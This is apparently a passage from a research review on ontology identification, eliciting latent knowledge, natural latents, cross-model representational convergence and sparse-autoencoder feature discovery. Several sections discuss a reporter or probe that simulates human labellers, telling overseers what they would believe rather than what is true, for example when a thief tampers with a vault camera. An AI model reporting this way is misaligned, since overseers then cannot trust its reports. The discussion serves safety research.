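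### Goals that refer to a lost concept

Before 2021, researchers mostly discussed ontology identification as a problem about an AI system's goals. In *Diamond maximizer* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, asks how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible if it had vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* defines diamond as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms.

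Even this definition may fail if the agent changes its model of the world. Suppose its programmers treat carbon atoms as basic objects, and the agent then discovers nuclear physics. The basic objects in its new model are protons and neutrons, so a goal defined in terms of carbon atoms may no longer have a definite meaning. A tutorial called *Ontology identification* describes the general problem as loading a goal into an agent whose representation of the world is likely to change in ways its developers did not foresee. Peter de Blanc had called this an "ontological crisis" in a 2011 paper.

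People could still recognize diamonds after they discovered the atomic nucleus, so some of these crises must be easy to resolve. But nobody had to write the resolution in advance as a program for a model they had not yet seen. ELK is more modest than specifying a complete goal, since the reporter only has to answer questions about a predictor that already exists. The reporter still needs a link between the word "diamond" and whatever the predictor uses in place of that concept.

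### Two directions of translation

ELK and discovery both require people to connect a model's concepts with their own. In ELK, researchers start with a human concept, such as "the diamond is in the room", and look for a function that computes its value from the model's activations. In discovery, they start with the activations and look for a function of them that is useful for some task but does not correspond to any concept they already have. If they find one, they still have to work out what it means.

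Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to plain questions with clear answers that people can already ask. This approach, which they call narrow elicitation, excludes explaining new concepts. They illustrate the limit with miasma, the bad air once blamed for disease. Suppose people who believe in miasma question an AI system that knows flu is caused by viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the questioners ask whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues think the system should say yes, because something real made the guests ill together and "miasma" is the questioners' only word for it. If a poisoner had instead targeted the people on the guest list, the system should say no. They accept that the boundaries are fuzzy here. A system could answer all such questions well and still never tell its questioners about viruses.

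Narrow elicitation even allows answers that would be useless to a scientist. Suppose someone uses technology that nobody understands to replace a person on camera with a doppelganger. The reporter must not answer that this is the same person who was there yesterday, but it may answer that the resemblance is a coincidence. People would then know that the ordinary explanation is false, which is enough for them to reject the plan. The reporter doesn't have to explain the technology, which is what a scientist would most want to know about.

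Christiano and colleagues accept this because they think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to learn, people can leave the harder questions to their future selves, who may have better concepts.

A solution to ELK would still help with discovery. The believers in miasma could ask whether the guests would have fallen ill if the windows had been open, or if they had not shared cups. Honest answers, in words they already know, would show them where their theory fails. They would still have to come up with the idea of viruses on their own, but with much better evidence. The benefit would be greater for unspecified concepts, since people could ask about a long list of familiar possibilities and trust the answers.

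Researchers who knew how a model represented every human concept could also look at what was left over. A part of z that none of the functions f used might contain an unnamed concept, but it might instead be noise or an intermediate step in a calculation. This search could miss a new concept that combines parts familiar concepts already use.

A way to discover a model's unfamiliar concepts would help with ELK by improving the labels. People who understood the physics behind an unfamiliar attack could recognise it and label cases that used to fool them. But learning the model's concepts would not show them where their own concepts are in the model. Someone who had mastered the best predictive model might still be unable to find the diamond in it. The builder's attempts to improve the labels ended at this same problem.

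The two projects also have different standards of success. Someone using microscope AI benefits from learning one new thing from the model, even if they miss a thousand others. The owner of the vault can get 999 correct answers and still lose the diamond because the next one is wrong. A method that finds only a few interesting concepts could therefore be excellent for science but inadequate for safety.

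In the hardest cases, it may not even be clear what an honest answer would be. Friedl and colleagues set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that people and the model share the same variables. They then ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's own model of the world. The illnesses blamed on miasma at least had a real cause, but there may be no such cause behind a question about whether a house is haunted, and a truthful answer would then have to reject the concept.

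Some critics complain that empirical work on ontology identification avoids the hard part. In one online discussion, a critic argued that researchers study only things they can recognise because those are easier to study. He expected existing methods to produce some easy findings and then stop making progress when a system had ideas that were new to humanity. Another participant replied that the field was small, that many questions could be tested but hadn't been, and that researchers could develop new methods. He suggested, for instance, comparing the features learned by image models and language models.

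The complaint is fair about probes, but less fair about methods that start from a model's choices, such as the search for new concepts in AlphaZero. Studying recognisable concepts makes sense for ELK, because the problem is to find a recognisable concept in a model that may represent it in an unrecognisable way.

### When a probe simulates its labellers

A probe is a simple reporter, and it can go wrong in the same way. Suppose researchers train one on the predictor's activations, using 1,000 cases that people labelled "diamond present" or "diamond absent". One direction in the activations may track whether the diamond is there, while another tracks whether a person watching the video would think it is. If the two agree in every labelled case, the probe may learn either direction or a mixture of both. Testing the probe on new cases does not help if people label those in the same way.

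A linear probe is too simple to work out what a person would think, so it can only become a human simulator if the model already does this and represents the result in a form the probe can read. A model that predicts camera footage might gain little from this, but language models learn to predict what people write, including their mistakes. If a fake tree is convincing, knowing that it looks real to someone is more useful for predicting whether they will call it a tree than knowing that it is fake. A language model may therefore represent human opinion at least as clearly as the truth.

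Training a probe without labels does not remove the ambiguity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites 2022 work in which Burns and colleagues found directions related to truth without labeling statements as true or false. Their method looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation. Truth has this property, but any consistent person's opinions do too.

A probe may also depend on something more superficial than opinion, such as the format of a statement. A researcher commenting on the post *Returning to ARC* informally described a very small test of probes on statements about whether one equation implies another. A probe detected the right answer well when the statements had the same format as in training, but its performance fell almost to chance when the format changed and the meaning stayed similar. This shows how a probe can fit its labels without finding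 the intended concept.

Researchers can check whether a probe tracks the truth or the original labellers' opinions by testing it on cases where the researchers know the answer but the labellers would get it wrong. For the vault, they could stage thefts that fool the observers. This only works for deceptions that somebody can devise, which excludes any that depend on concepts nobody has. Until a probe labelled "diamond" passes such a test, it may be detecting the concept "looks like a diamond to people", which is much less useful for guarding a vault.

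### The Alignment Research Center's work in 2025 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress on ELK within a year. By 2025 their organisation, ARC, was working on the more basic problem of explaining a network's behaviour at all. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC's Eric Neyman describes the aim as estimating how often a model will behave in a certain way, and doing so more efficiently than by running the model on random inputs.

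Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent events, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is then one in 10¹⁸, and measuring this directly would take roughly 10¹⁸ random trials. Someone who knew about the three events could estimate each probability separately with about three million trials in total. ARC wants explanations that capture this kind of structure, though usually far more complicated, in a formal language that an algorithm can use. Neyman writes that an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. Nobody has to understand the concepts in an explanation to use it, which avoids the naming obstacle but also means that the explanation may teach people nothing.

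The diamond question is still open. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher's own 2026 account of the plan, describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part. It would reveal when a result looks good for the wrong reasons, such as when someone has tampered with the camera. The researcher says that nobody has turned this idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly on hold while ARC works on explaining ordinary good performance.

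Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems that broadly surpass people make its work obsolete. He explains in the comments that ARC is starting with computations it can define precisely, and will then move on to things people can observe, and later to hidden facts such as the presence of a diamond. He hopes to define the diamond as whatever causes certain patterns in people's observations, but says his ideas about this are "far from a complete story".

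When a commenter asked what ARC's approach would reveal about a chess program, Christiano replied that a good explanation should predict how often the program would win from a given position, with less computation than playing the games. He said it might also allow the rules of chess to be extracted, if someone could pose a precise question whose answer was the rules, but it would not make it possible to explain the rules to a person. The account of ARC's 2026 plan makes a similar point about AlphaZero. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, specifies everything about the trained network, but a grandmaster could read the whole program without learning any of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

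## The case that people and machines arrive at the same concepts

Some researchers think the world largely determines which concepts are worth having. They therefore doubt the assumption behind worries about unnamed concepts, that a capable model might divide up the world very differently from people. For example, a concept of dogs is very useful for predicting what animals will do, while a concept that covers dogs on Tuesdays and umbrellas on other days is useless for this. Any sufficiently good learner should therefore end up with the first concept and not the second. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls such concepts natural abstractions, and the natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that a wide variety of minds will converge on them.

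People largely form the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. "Dog" could mean one particular dog, its tail or anything brown, so a child who learns the word that quickly must have narrowed down the likely meanings before hearing it. But children have similar brains as well as a shared world, so their agreement doesn't show that machines would form the same concepts.

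*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) gives three reasons to expect neural networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. If there is a best representation, larger networks are more likely to find it. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, which narrows the range further. On this view, a model that outperforms people would do so mostly with concepts that people already have or could learn without great effort.

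### A theorem about translation

Two models can make identical predictions and still work differently inside, a point that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell ask when, despite this, one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains one of the first agent's own concepts.

Their agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each agent explains the connection between X₁ and X₂ with a latent, a hidden variable in the agent's own model. Two conditions matter:

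- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent. Someone who knows the latent learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is close to being one. Measuring any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once someone knows the temperature, the exact motion of molecules in one chunk reveals almost nothing about a distant chunk.

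The central theorem is that a latent Λ that satisfies mediation determines any latent Λ′ that satisfies redundancy. If some value of Λ left Λ′ equally likely to be "high" or "low", the two conditions would contradict each other. By redundancy, Alice could read Λ′ off either X₁ or X₂, and the two readings would always match. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so the readings would disagree half the time, like two separate coin tosses. The same contradiction arises for any odds short of certainty, so each value of Λ must allow only one value of Λ′.

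Therefore, if Alice's latent is natural and Bob's fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂, Bob's latent determines Alice's. If both are natural, each determines the other.

Among latents that satisfy mediation, only natural ones carry this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent, because someone who already knows X₁ learns nothing by looking at it again. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's latent can follow from both choices only if she can recover it from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

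### Two batches of coin flips

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias p, its probability of landing heads. Alice flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. The share of heads in either batch estimates p with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1,000), which is at most about 0.016. A coin with a bias of 0.7 might give 706 heads in one batch and 691 in the other, so either batch alone leads to nearly the same estimate. The flips are also independent given the bias, so someone who knows p learns nothing about the second batch from the first. These two properties make the bias an approximate natural latent.

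Bob might predict the same flips with a large neural network that has no obvious variable for the bias. If researchers find activations in his network that mediate between the two batches, those activations must approximately encode the bias, however strange they look. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* uses a similar example with a die to show how the theorem could help interpretability research.

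Other variables fail one of the conditions. Whether the coin lands mostly heads is easy to tell from either batch unless the coin is nearly fair, so it is roughly redundant. But it does not mediate, because even among coins that land mostly heads, 900 heads in the first batch makes 900 heads in the second much more likely than 600. The complete record of the first batch mediates but is not redundant, because nobody could reconstruct it from the second batch. If Alice used that record as her latent and Bob used the record of the second batch, neither could work out the other's latent.

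The theorem allows for some error in both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Someone who knows Λ has an uncertainty about Λ′ of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. They calculate this for the majority result of a batch, assuming that every bias is equally likely at the start. Someone who has seen one batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other, nearly all of it from coins close to fair. The bias mediates exactly, so someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

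The bias itself is a harder case, because no finite batch reveals all its decimal places. Rounding the bias makes it easier to recover, but the batches still share some information about the removed digits. Wentworth and Lorell also use a looser definition of redundancy, under which either batch adds little information about the latent once the other is known. In *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, they argued that whenever a latent meets the looser definition, there is also a latent that meets the strict one. They later found an error in the proof and posted a new one in August 2026.

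### What the theorem leaves open

Alice and Bob must agree on their predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they can disagree about everything else. Small disagreements about these predictions can undermine the guarantee even when small errors in the other conditions would not. This is a serious limit for microscope AI, where people usually inspect a model because it predicts something better than they can. If a model can predict from a scan who will fall ill and doctors cannot, the theorem does not directly apply to the knowledge doctors most want.

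It is also unclear how many useful concepts meet the conditions. Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* predicts that everyday concepts such as cars, trees and rolling will require more complicated structures built from several latents. The redundancy condition is especially strict because it excludes anything that leaves a trace in only one place. In the SmartVault, nobody can recover the diamond's location from the video once a thief has tampered with the camera, so the theorem offers no guarantee in the very case where people would want one.

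Even when a translation exists, it may be impractical to find or use. An encrypted message may determine the original text, but someone without the key may still be unable to recover it. Training could also produce a human simulator instead of the correct translation.

People may have all the information they need to form a concept without forming it. A gambler who wrote down every roll of a die could in principle work out its bias, but people gambled with dice for thousands of years before anyone developed a theory of probability. A concept can therefore be natural and still have no name. This weakens the natural abstraction hypothesis as a reply to the argument from labels, because a model may arrive at some concepts before people do, even if all good learners eventually converge. The hypothesis better supports the hope that people could understand those concepts once somebody found them.

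### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

Wentworth thinks most human concepts will probably translate into the ontology of a powerful AI system. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he calls this his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky. By his account, Yudkowsky expects such systems to have fundamentally alien ontologies, at least where it matters. Wentworth gives that view a probability of about 10–20%. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks people could not reliably tell a powerful system what they want, because a faithful translation of their concepts into its terms would be extremely long, and training would have to instil that translation very precisely.

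Yudkowsky's reply in the comments is more moderate than this description suggests. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system, because the concept helps predict the natural world. He expects less overlap with human concepts about what the system can do, and least with what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. For example, a system that never experiences effort might lack the reflective concept "easy to understand" and instead sort problems by which of seven kinds of method works on them. He also considers human values heavily reflective.

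Another commenter objects that an AI system that predicts people well will need some representation of their values, because those values affect what people do. This is plausible, but representing human values to predict people is different from using those values to make decisions.

The disagreement matters less for learning about proteins than for giving an AI system goals. Both men expect some overlap in concepts that describe the natural world, which are the ones scientists would most like to learn from a model. But physicists already know about electrons, and neither position settles how much effort it would take to learn a similar concept that they had not yet discovered.

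### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the idea after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. In the analogy, images and sentences are two kinds of shadow, and a model could learn about the same world from either.

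Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models. Models that performed well on a range of tasks represented images more similarly to one another than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each image, they found the ten other images that the vision model represented most similarly to it. They did the same for its caption in the language model, then measured how many of the ten matched. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two matches in ten. They left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

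They also proved that convergence would occur in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. They considered a learner that distinguishes things that occur close together from things paired at random. With enough data, the similarity it assigns to two things approaches the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant. The ratio is how often the two things occur together divided by how often they would do so by chance. Suppose cups and saucers each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%. By chance, they would appear together in only 0.01% of scenes, so the ratio is 50 and its natural logarithm is about 3.9. In the idealised world, these frequencies would be the same in images and text, so learners trained on either would arrive at the same similarities.

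Real images and sentences correspond less neatly. Huh and colleagues note that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. They also restrict their argument to models that perform many tasks. A system that only predicts protein structures might find shortcuts that no other model uses, and such specialised systems are among the most promising subjects for microscope AI.

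### Tests of convergence among models

Later work has supported a weaker version of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that networks can score as similar merely because they are large. Networks with more activations per layer get higher scores on some measures even when the data are random. Networks with more layers have more pairs of layers to compare, which raises the highest score among those pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions among the images and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.

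This changed the results for measures that compare the overall pattern of similarities. For one of these, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the measure based on nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. So better language models matched vision models better on which items were close together, but not on how far apart the items were.

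*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that even this agreement is coarse. Among 1,024 items, the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and models can agree on many of them just by recognising broad categories. When Koepke and colleagues searched among 15 million items instead, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That was still far above chance, but pairs of vision models or pairs of language models scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections. A vision model and a language model can both choose sensible neighbours and still disagree. Given a photograph of a car, for example, the vision model may find another car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

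Longer captions increased agreement between vision and language models only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text does not explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also ranked language models by their scores on reasoning and knowledge tests, and found that among recent models, higher scores no longer came with closer agreement with vision models. They compare vision and language models to animals whose different senses give them only partly overlapping views of the world, such as a tick that detects heat and a bat that hears echoes.

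Some of the similarity may come from the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models were more alike before training than after it, with CKA similarity scores of 0.864 and 0.612 respectively. This drop is hard to explain if the models' similarity comes from the world they learn about.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as convergence. Shi, Han and colleagues show in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) that studies can reach different conclusions because their criteria are stricter or looser. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves a strong form of convergence under special conditions. The proof concerns networks that learn by predicting their own representation of one view of something from another view. If images and text depict the same world and the paired views relate the same states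 of it, the best solutions for images and for text differ at most by a rotation, which preserves every length and angle.

The best recent evidence for convergence is Murphy and Brostow's *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026). For each of thousands of words, they found the direction in a model's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They compared how these directions were arranged in language models from different families. The similarity reached 0.78 in the later layers, compared with almost zero when they shuffled the words. Part of this similarity came from the final step that turns activations into words, which scored 0.64 without the earlier layers.

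They also used some of the words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, then tested it on other words. Between language models, the rotation was 92% as effective as the best linear map at changing the second model's output. They also took the difference between the "elephant" and "dog" directions in a model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that accepts images. When they added it while that model processed a photograph of a dog, the model's answer changed to "elephant". The method also worked on image classifiers that had never been trained on text.

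This test is more demanding than comparing similarity scores, because the shared structure affects what the models do. But the experiments used only concepts that already have names, such as common English words and labelled image classes. They show that separately trained models can share a concept such as "elephant", though each model could still have many unnamed concepts of its own. Unnamed concepts may be more common among fine distinctions, where Koepke and colleagues found much less agreement.

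### Convergence with people

Models could converge with each other without converging with people. For example, if every good image classifier relied on background textures that people ignore, the classifiers would become more like each other but less like people.

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports signs of this convergence in vision models. As models improved at recognising objects, their activations at first became better at predicting how neurons in a monkey's visual cortex respond to images. This continued until models reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and explained about half the variation in the neurons' responses. Beyond that point, more accurate models predicted the responses less well.

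Linsley and colleagues also asked people to highlight the parts of images that they found important for recognising objects, and compared these with the parts that affected the models' decisions. The match improved and then fell sharply as models became more accurate and relied more on backgrounds, textures and even labels in the picture. Training models to use the same features as people reversed some of the divergence. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the models' unfamiliar strategies may be very useful for analysing medical images, where people might learn something by examining the models. But a watermark can also be a good clue to what a photograph shows, and discovering that a model uses one would teach people nothing about animals or disease.

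*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) reports the opposite trend. In its sample, better vision models were more similar both to each other and to human visual cortex. The results may differ partly because the studies used different models and because this one used human rather than monkey brains. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that predicting brain activity well may not be enough to show that a model works like a brain, so neither trend settles whether the models share human concepts.

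Language models learn from human writing, so they could acquire human concepts even if little about the world favoured those concepts. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, asked 77 models which of two objects was more similar to a third, using 128 familiar objects such as a lion and a banjo. They compared the results with a similarity map derived from 4.7 million human judgements. Models trained to follow instructions were closer to the human map, while the number of parameters had limited influence. Size should have mattered more if larger models resembled people just because they modelled the world better.

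The resemblance is also uneven. Hong, Shao and Feng (2026), in *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, had 20 people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 words on ten aspects of meaning. They used the ratings to predict how listeners' brain activity followed a speaker's during stories. Larger models were closer to people, but the models differed most from people on whether something is alive, how emotional it is and how social it is. This loosely fits Yudkowsky's expectation about concepts that depend on the mind using them, but it is weak evidence for his view because the models were rating human words and may reason with different concepts.

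AlphaZero never learned from human games, so the human concepts found in it are better evidence that a task can lead people and machines to the same ideas.

### Could a concept be untranslatable?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that it makes no sense to speak of a completely untranslatable way of thinking. If two groups have different conceptual schemes, he reasoned, they must speak languages that cannot be translated into each other. But if nobody could translate any of a creature's utterances, nobody would have grounds for calling them a language. Davidson also argued that people have no grasp of truth in another language apart from translation, so they cannot defend the idea of an untranslatable language by saying that its sentences could still be true. For example, an English speaker explains when the German sentence "Schnee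 ist weiss" is true by translating it and saying that it is true if snow is white.

Davidson also considered languages that are only partly translatable. He argued that to interpret a stranger, a listener has to assume that most of what the stranger believes is true. When the two seem to divide up the world differently, the listener can usually describe this as a disagreement about facts, and nothing settles which description is right. Davidson thought the idea of a conceptual scheme separate from the world it describes was confused, so he did not conclude that everyone shares one.

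This argument gives some reason to doubt that a model's concepts could all be alien to people, but it has much less bearing on any single concept. A concept without a human name may still be translatable, just as English speakers can learn what the Korean word *jeong* means. The obstacle to discovery comes before translation, when nobody knows the concept exists.

The argument is also weaker for AI models than for strangers, because researchers have evidence other than speech. They can see that a program wins games, and they can change its activations and observe what happens to its moves. This evidence could show that the program uses a distinction before anyone can describe it. Thomas Nagel raised a related objection to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He observed that people who never developed beyond the mental age of nine could not understand general relativity, but the theory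 would still be true and other people could still understand it. Adults might likewise be unable to understand things that a more capable mind could.

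## The case for finding concepts first and naming them afterwards

Some researchers suggest that if nobody can say in advance which concepts to look for, an algorithm can list whatever a model represents, and people can work out the meanings afterwards. The search can then begin without names or sorted examples. Somebody still has to describe each concept at the end, and a concept that people have no word for can be missed at that stage.

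### Listing features with a sparse autoencoder

Reading a language model's neurons one at a time does not produce a useful list, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations so that each entry is more likely to have one meaning. Its encoder turns a vector of activations z into a list of feature values s, which is often much longer than z but consists almost entirely of zeros. Its decoder stores one direction for each feature, multiplies each direction by the feature's value, and adds up the results to get ẑ, an approximation of z. Training adjusts both parts to minimise this loss:

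‖ẑ − z‖² + λ‖s‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature values, multiplied by a constant λ, which discourages the encoder from using many features at once. Suppose λ is 0.1 and an encoding has two active features, with values 3 and 1, and a squared error of 0.2. Its loss is 0.2 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.6. A more accurate encoding might have an error of 0.05 but use ten features whose values add up to 9. Its loss is 0.05 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.95, so training favours the first encoding. Many recent versions drop the penalty and keep the K largest feature values, setting the rest to zero.

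The design assumes that a large collection of texts involves a huge number of concepts but any one text involves few. A headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon might need features for tennis, the two players, England and a one-sided win. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that nothing in training rewards features that people can read. Unreadable features would do just as well if they gave an equally good approximation. This helps discovery because the listing step has no built-in preference for concepts people already have.

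### Labelling the features

A sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features, so researchers usually ask a language model to label them. They show it texts on which a feature has a high value and others on which it has a low value, and ask what the first group has in common. To score the label, they have a language model mark which texts in a new set contain the labelled concept, and compare its marks with the feature's values.

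*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) scored the labels of two autoencoders with about 32,000 features each. It tested each label on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72. A quarter of the labels scored below 0.62, so they were of little use for predicting when the feature was active.

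### Known and unknown concepts

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders fell after two large evaluations in 2025. In one, as Peng and colleagues recount, researchers trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Those that used an autoencoder's features did no better than those that used the model's activations directly. In the other, which tested 500 concepts, several simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected the concepts better than autoencoders did. Prompting and further training were also better at making a model's answers include a chosen concept. Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded by giving autoencoder research a lower priority.

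Peng and colleagues reply that all of these tasks begin with a concept somebody has already chosen. Sparse autoencoders are at a disadvantage on such tasks because their approximation loses some of the information in the activations. But the simpler methods are less suited to producing a list of candidate concepts, and the positive results for sparse autoencoders come from tasks where the goal is to find the concept.

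In one such task, Movva and colleagues looked for what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on vectors representing the texts, selected the features that best predicted engagement, and only then had a language model label those features. More of the resulting hypotheses were statistically significant than with topic modelling or prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. Lindsey and colleagues gave a language model the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had already chosen its rhyme. Experiments that changed the activations confirmed this.

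These are real discoveries, but they involve concepts that people already have names for, such as rabbits. Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean unspecified concepts. Their evidence supports the practical view well for those concepts but does not test it on unnamed ones. Their definitions also leave little room for unnamed concepts, because a concept is identified by a description in ordinary language, and a feature counts as interpretable only if it tracks one such concept.

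### What happens to a concept the labeller has no word for

A language model can only label features with words it has. If a feature tracks a real pattern that has no name, the model may use the nearest familiar word, write a long description, or produce a label that fits badly.

A label that is nearly right is the hardest of these to notice. Šekrst and Geld repeat a warning from the OpenAI researchers who first automated labelling that the scores can't be used to tell whether a label captures what a feature does or something correlated with it. Suppose a feature for an unnamed concept is active on 100 test passages, 90 of which are surprising, and inactive on another 100, ten of which are surprising. The label "surprise" gets 180 of the 200 passages right and scores 0.9, far above the average that Paulo and Belrose found. The other 20 passages are the only evidence that the concept differs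 from surprise, and they look like ordinary errors.

Automatic labels are typically a phrase or a sentence, so a concept that takes a page to explain will probably score badly, even though a longer description could be more accurate.

Researchers handle badly scoring features differently depending on the purpose of the study. Movva and colleagues selected features before labelling them, so a feature that is hard to label can pass the first stage, but it can still be lost later. Peng and colleagues recommend checking each hypothesis by annotating the texts for the labelled concept, without further use of the activations. They count this as a strength because it catches unreliable features. But if a feature predicts clicks because it tracks an unnamed concept, and its label is poor, the annotations will be based on the label, the prediction will fail, and the researchers will drop the hypothesis.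 Paulo and Belrose kept low-scoring labels in their statistics but chose the examples they printed partly for high scores. Neither procedure uses a low score as a possible sign of something new.

A feature may get a low score because it combines familiar concepts rather than representing an unnamed one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature that responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the robots of the Transformers franchise. No sensible label covers all three, but a much larger autoencoder had separate features for them. A hard-to-label feature is a better candidate for an unnamed concept if it also predicts an outcome that the labelled features do not.

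### Whether the features depend on the method

The practical view also assumes that the list reflects the model. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two sparse autoencoders on the same language model, with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They paired the features of the two as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if both its encoder and decoder directions were very similar. Only 42% of the features were shared in Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% in the larger Llama 3 8B.

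Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unmatched features slowly. With nine of them, about 35% of one autoencoder's features still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of the unmatched features were easy to understand. One tracked abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87, but the nearest feature in the other autoencoder was unrelated. Failing to find a concept among one autoencoder's features is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Paulo and Belrose regard the features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. They also found that autoencoders trained with the penalty on feature values agreed more than those that kept only the K largest values.

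*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives a less worrying picture. Features that reappear across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. In artificial data with known structure, different runs could find the same low-dimensional region of the activation space and divide it up differently, just as two surveyors could map the same field using different axes, one measuring north and east and the other north-east and north-west. If a model represents an unnamed concept as a region like this, labelling features one at a time could miss it even if every autoencoder had found it.

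Peng, Kleinberg and Garg go further and defend the idea that a model has one true list of features. They start from the hypothesis that each activation vector is a sum of a few "atomic" directions, at most K out of a total of M. They prove that, if the inputs combine these directions in enough ways, no other list can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K features at a time. A list with fewer than M features in total would need at least 2K at a time for some inputs.

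Their second result concerns autoencoders too small to hold every atom. Under certain conditions, a well-trained one recovers the most common atoms first, and a larger one adds rarer ones. To illustrate why training favors separate concepts, they describe someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. This person might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then need a second word, "nosidewalk", to describe a tree on its own, so it is more efficient to have separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk".

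To test the theory, they trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn each text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions found by an autoencoder with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger ones. Autoencoders trained on different data shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with typically 1% for principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

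These results make it harder to dismiss the features as products of the method, but they do not contradict Paulo and Belrose. The tests varied the size of the autoencoder and the data, not just the seed, and used a different kind of model. Features also counted as a match if their decoder directions were similar, even if their encoders differed.

Even if the theory is right, a valuable scientific concept might be among the last that autoencoders find. As autoencoders get larger, they find concepts roughly in order of how common they are, and such a concept might matter in only a few examples out of millions. Researchers could make it more common by choosing specialised data, but they would need some idea of where it was likely to occur.

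### Training a new word and asking what it means

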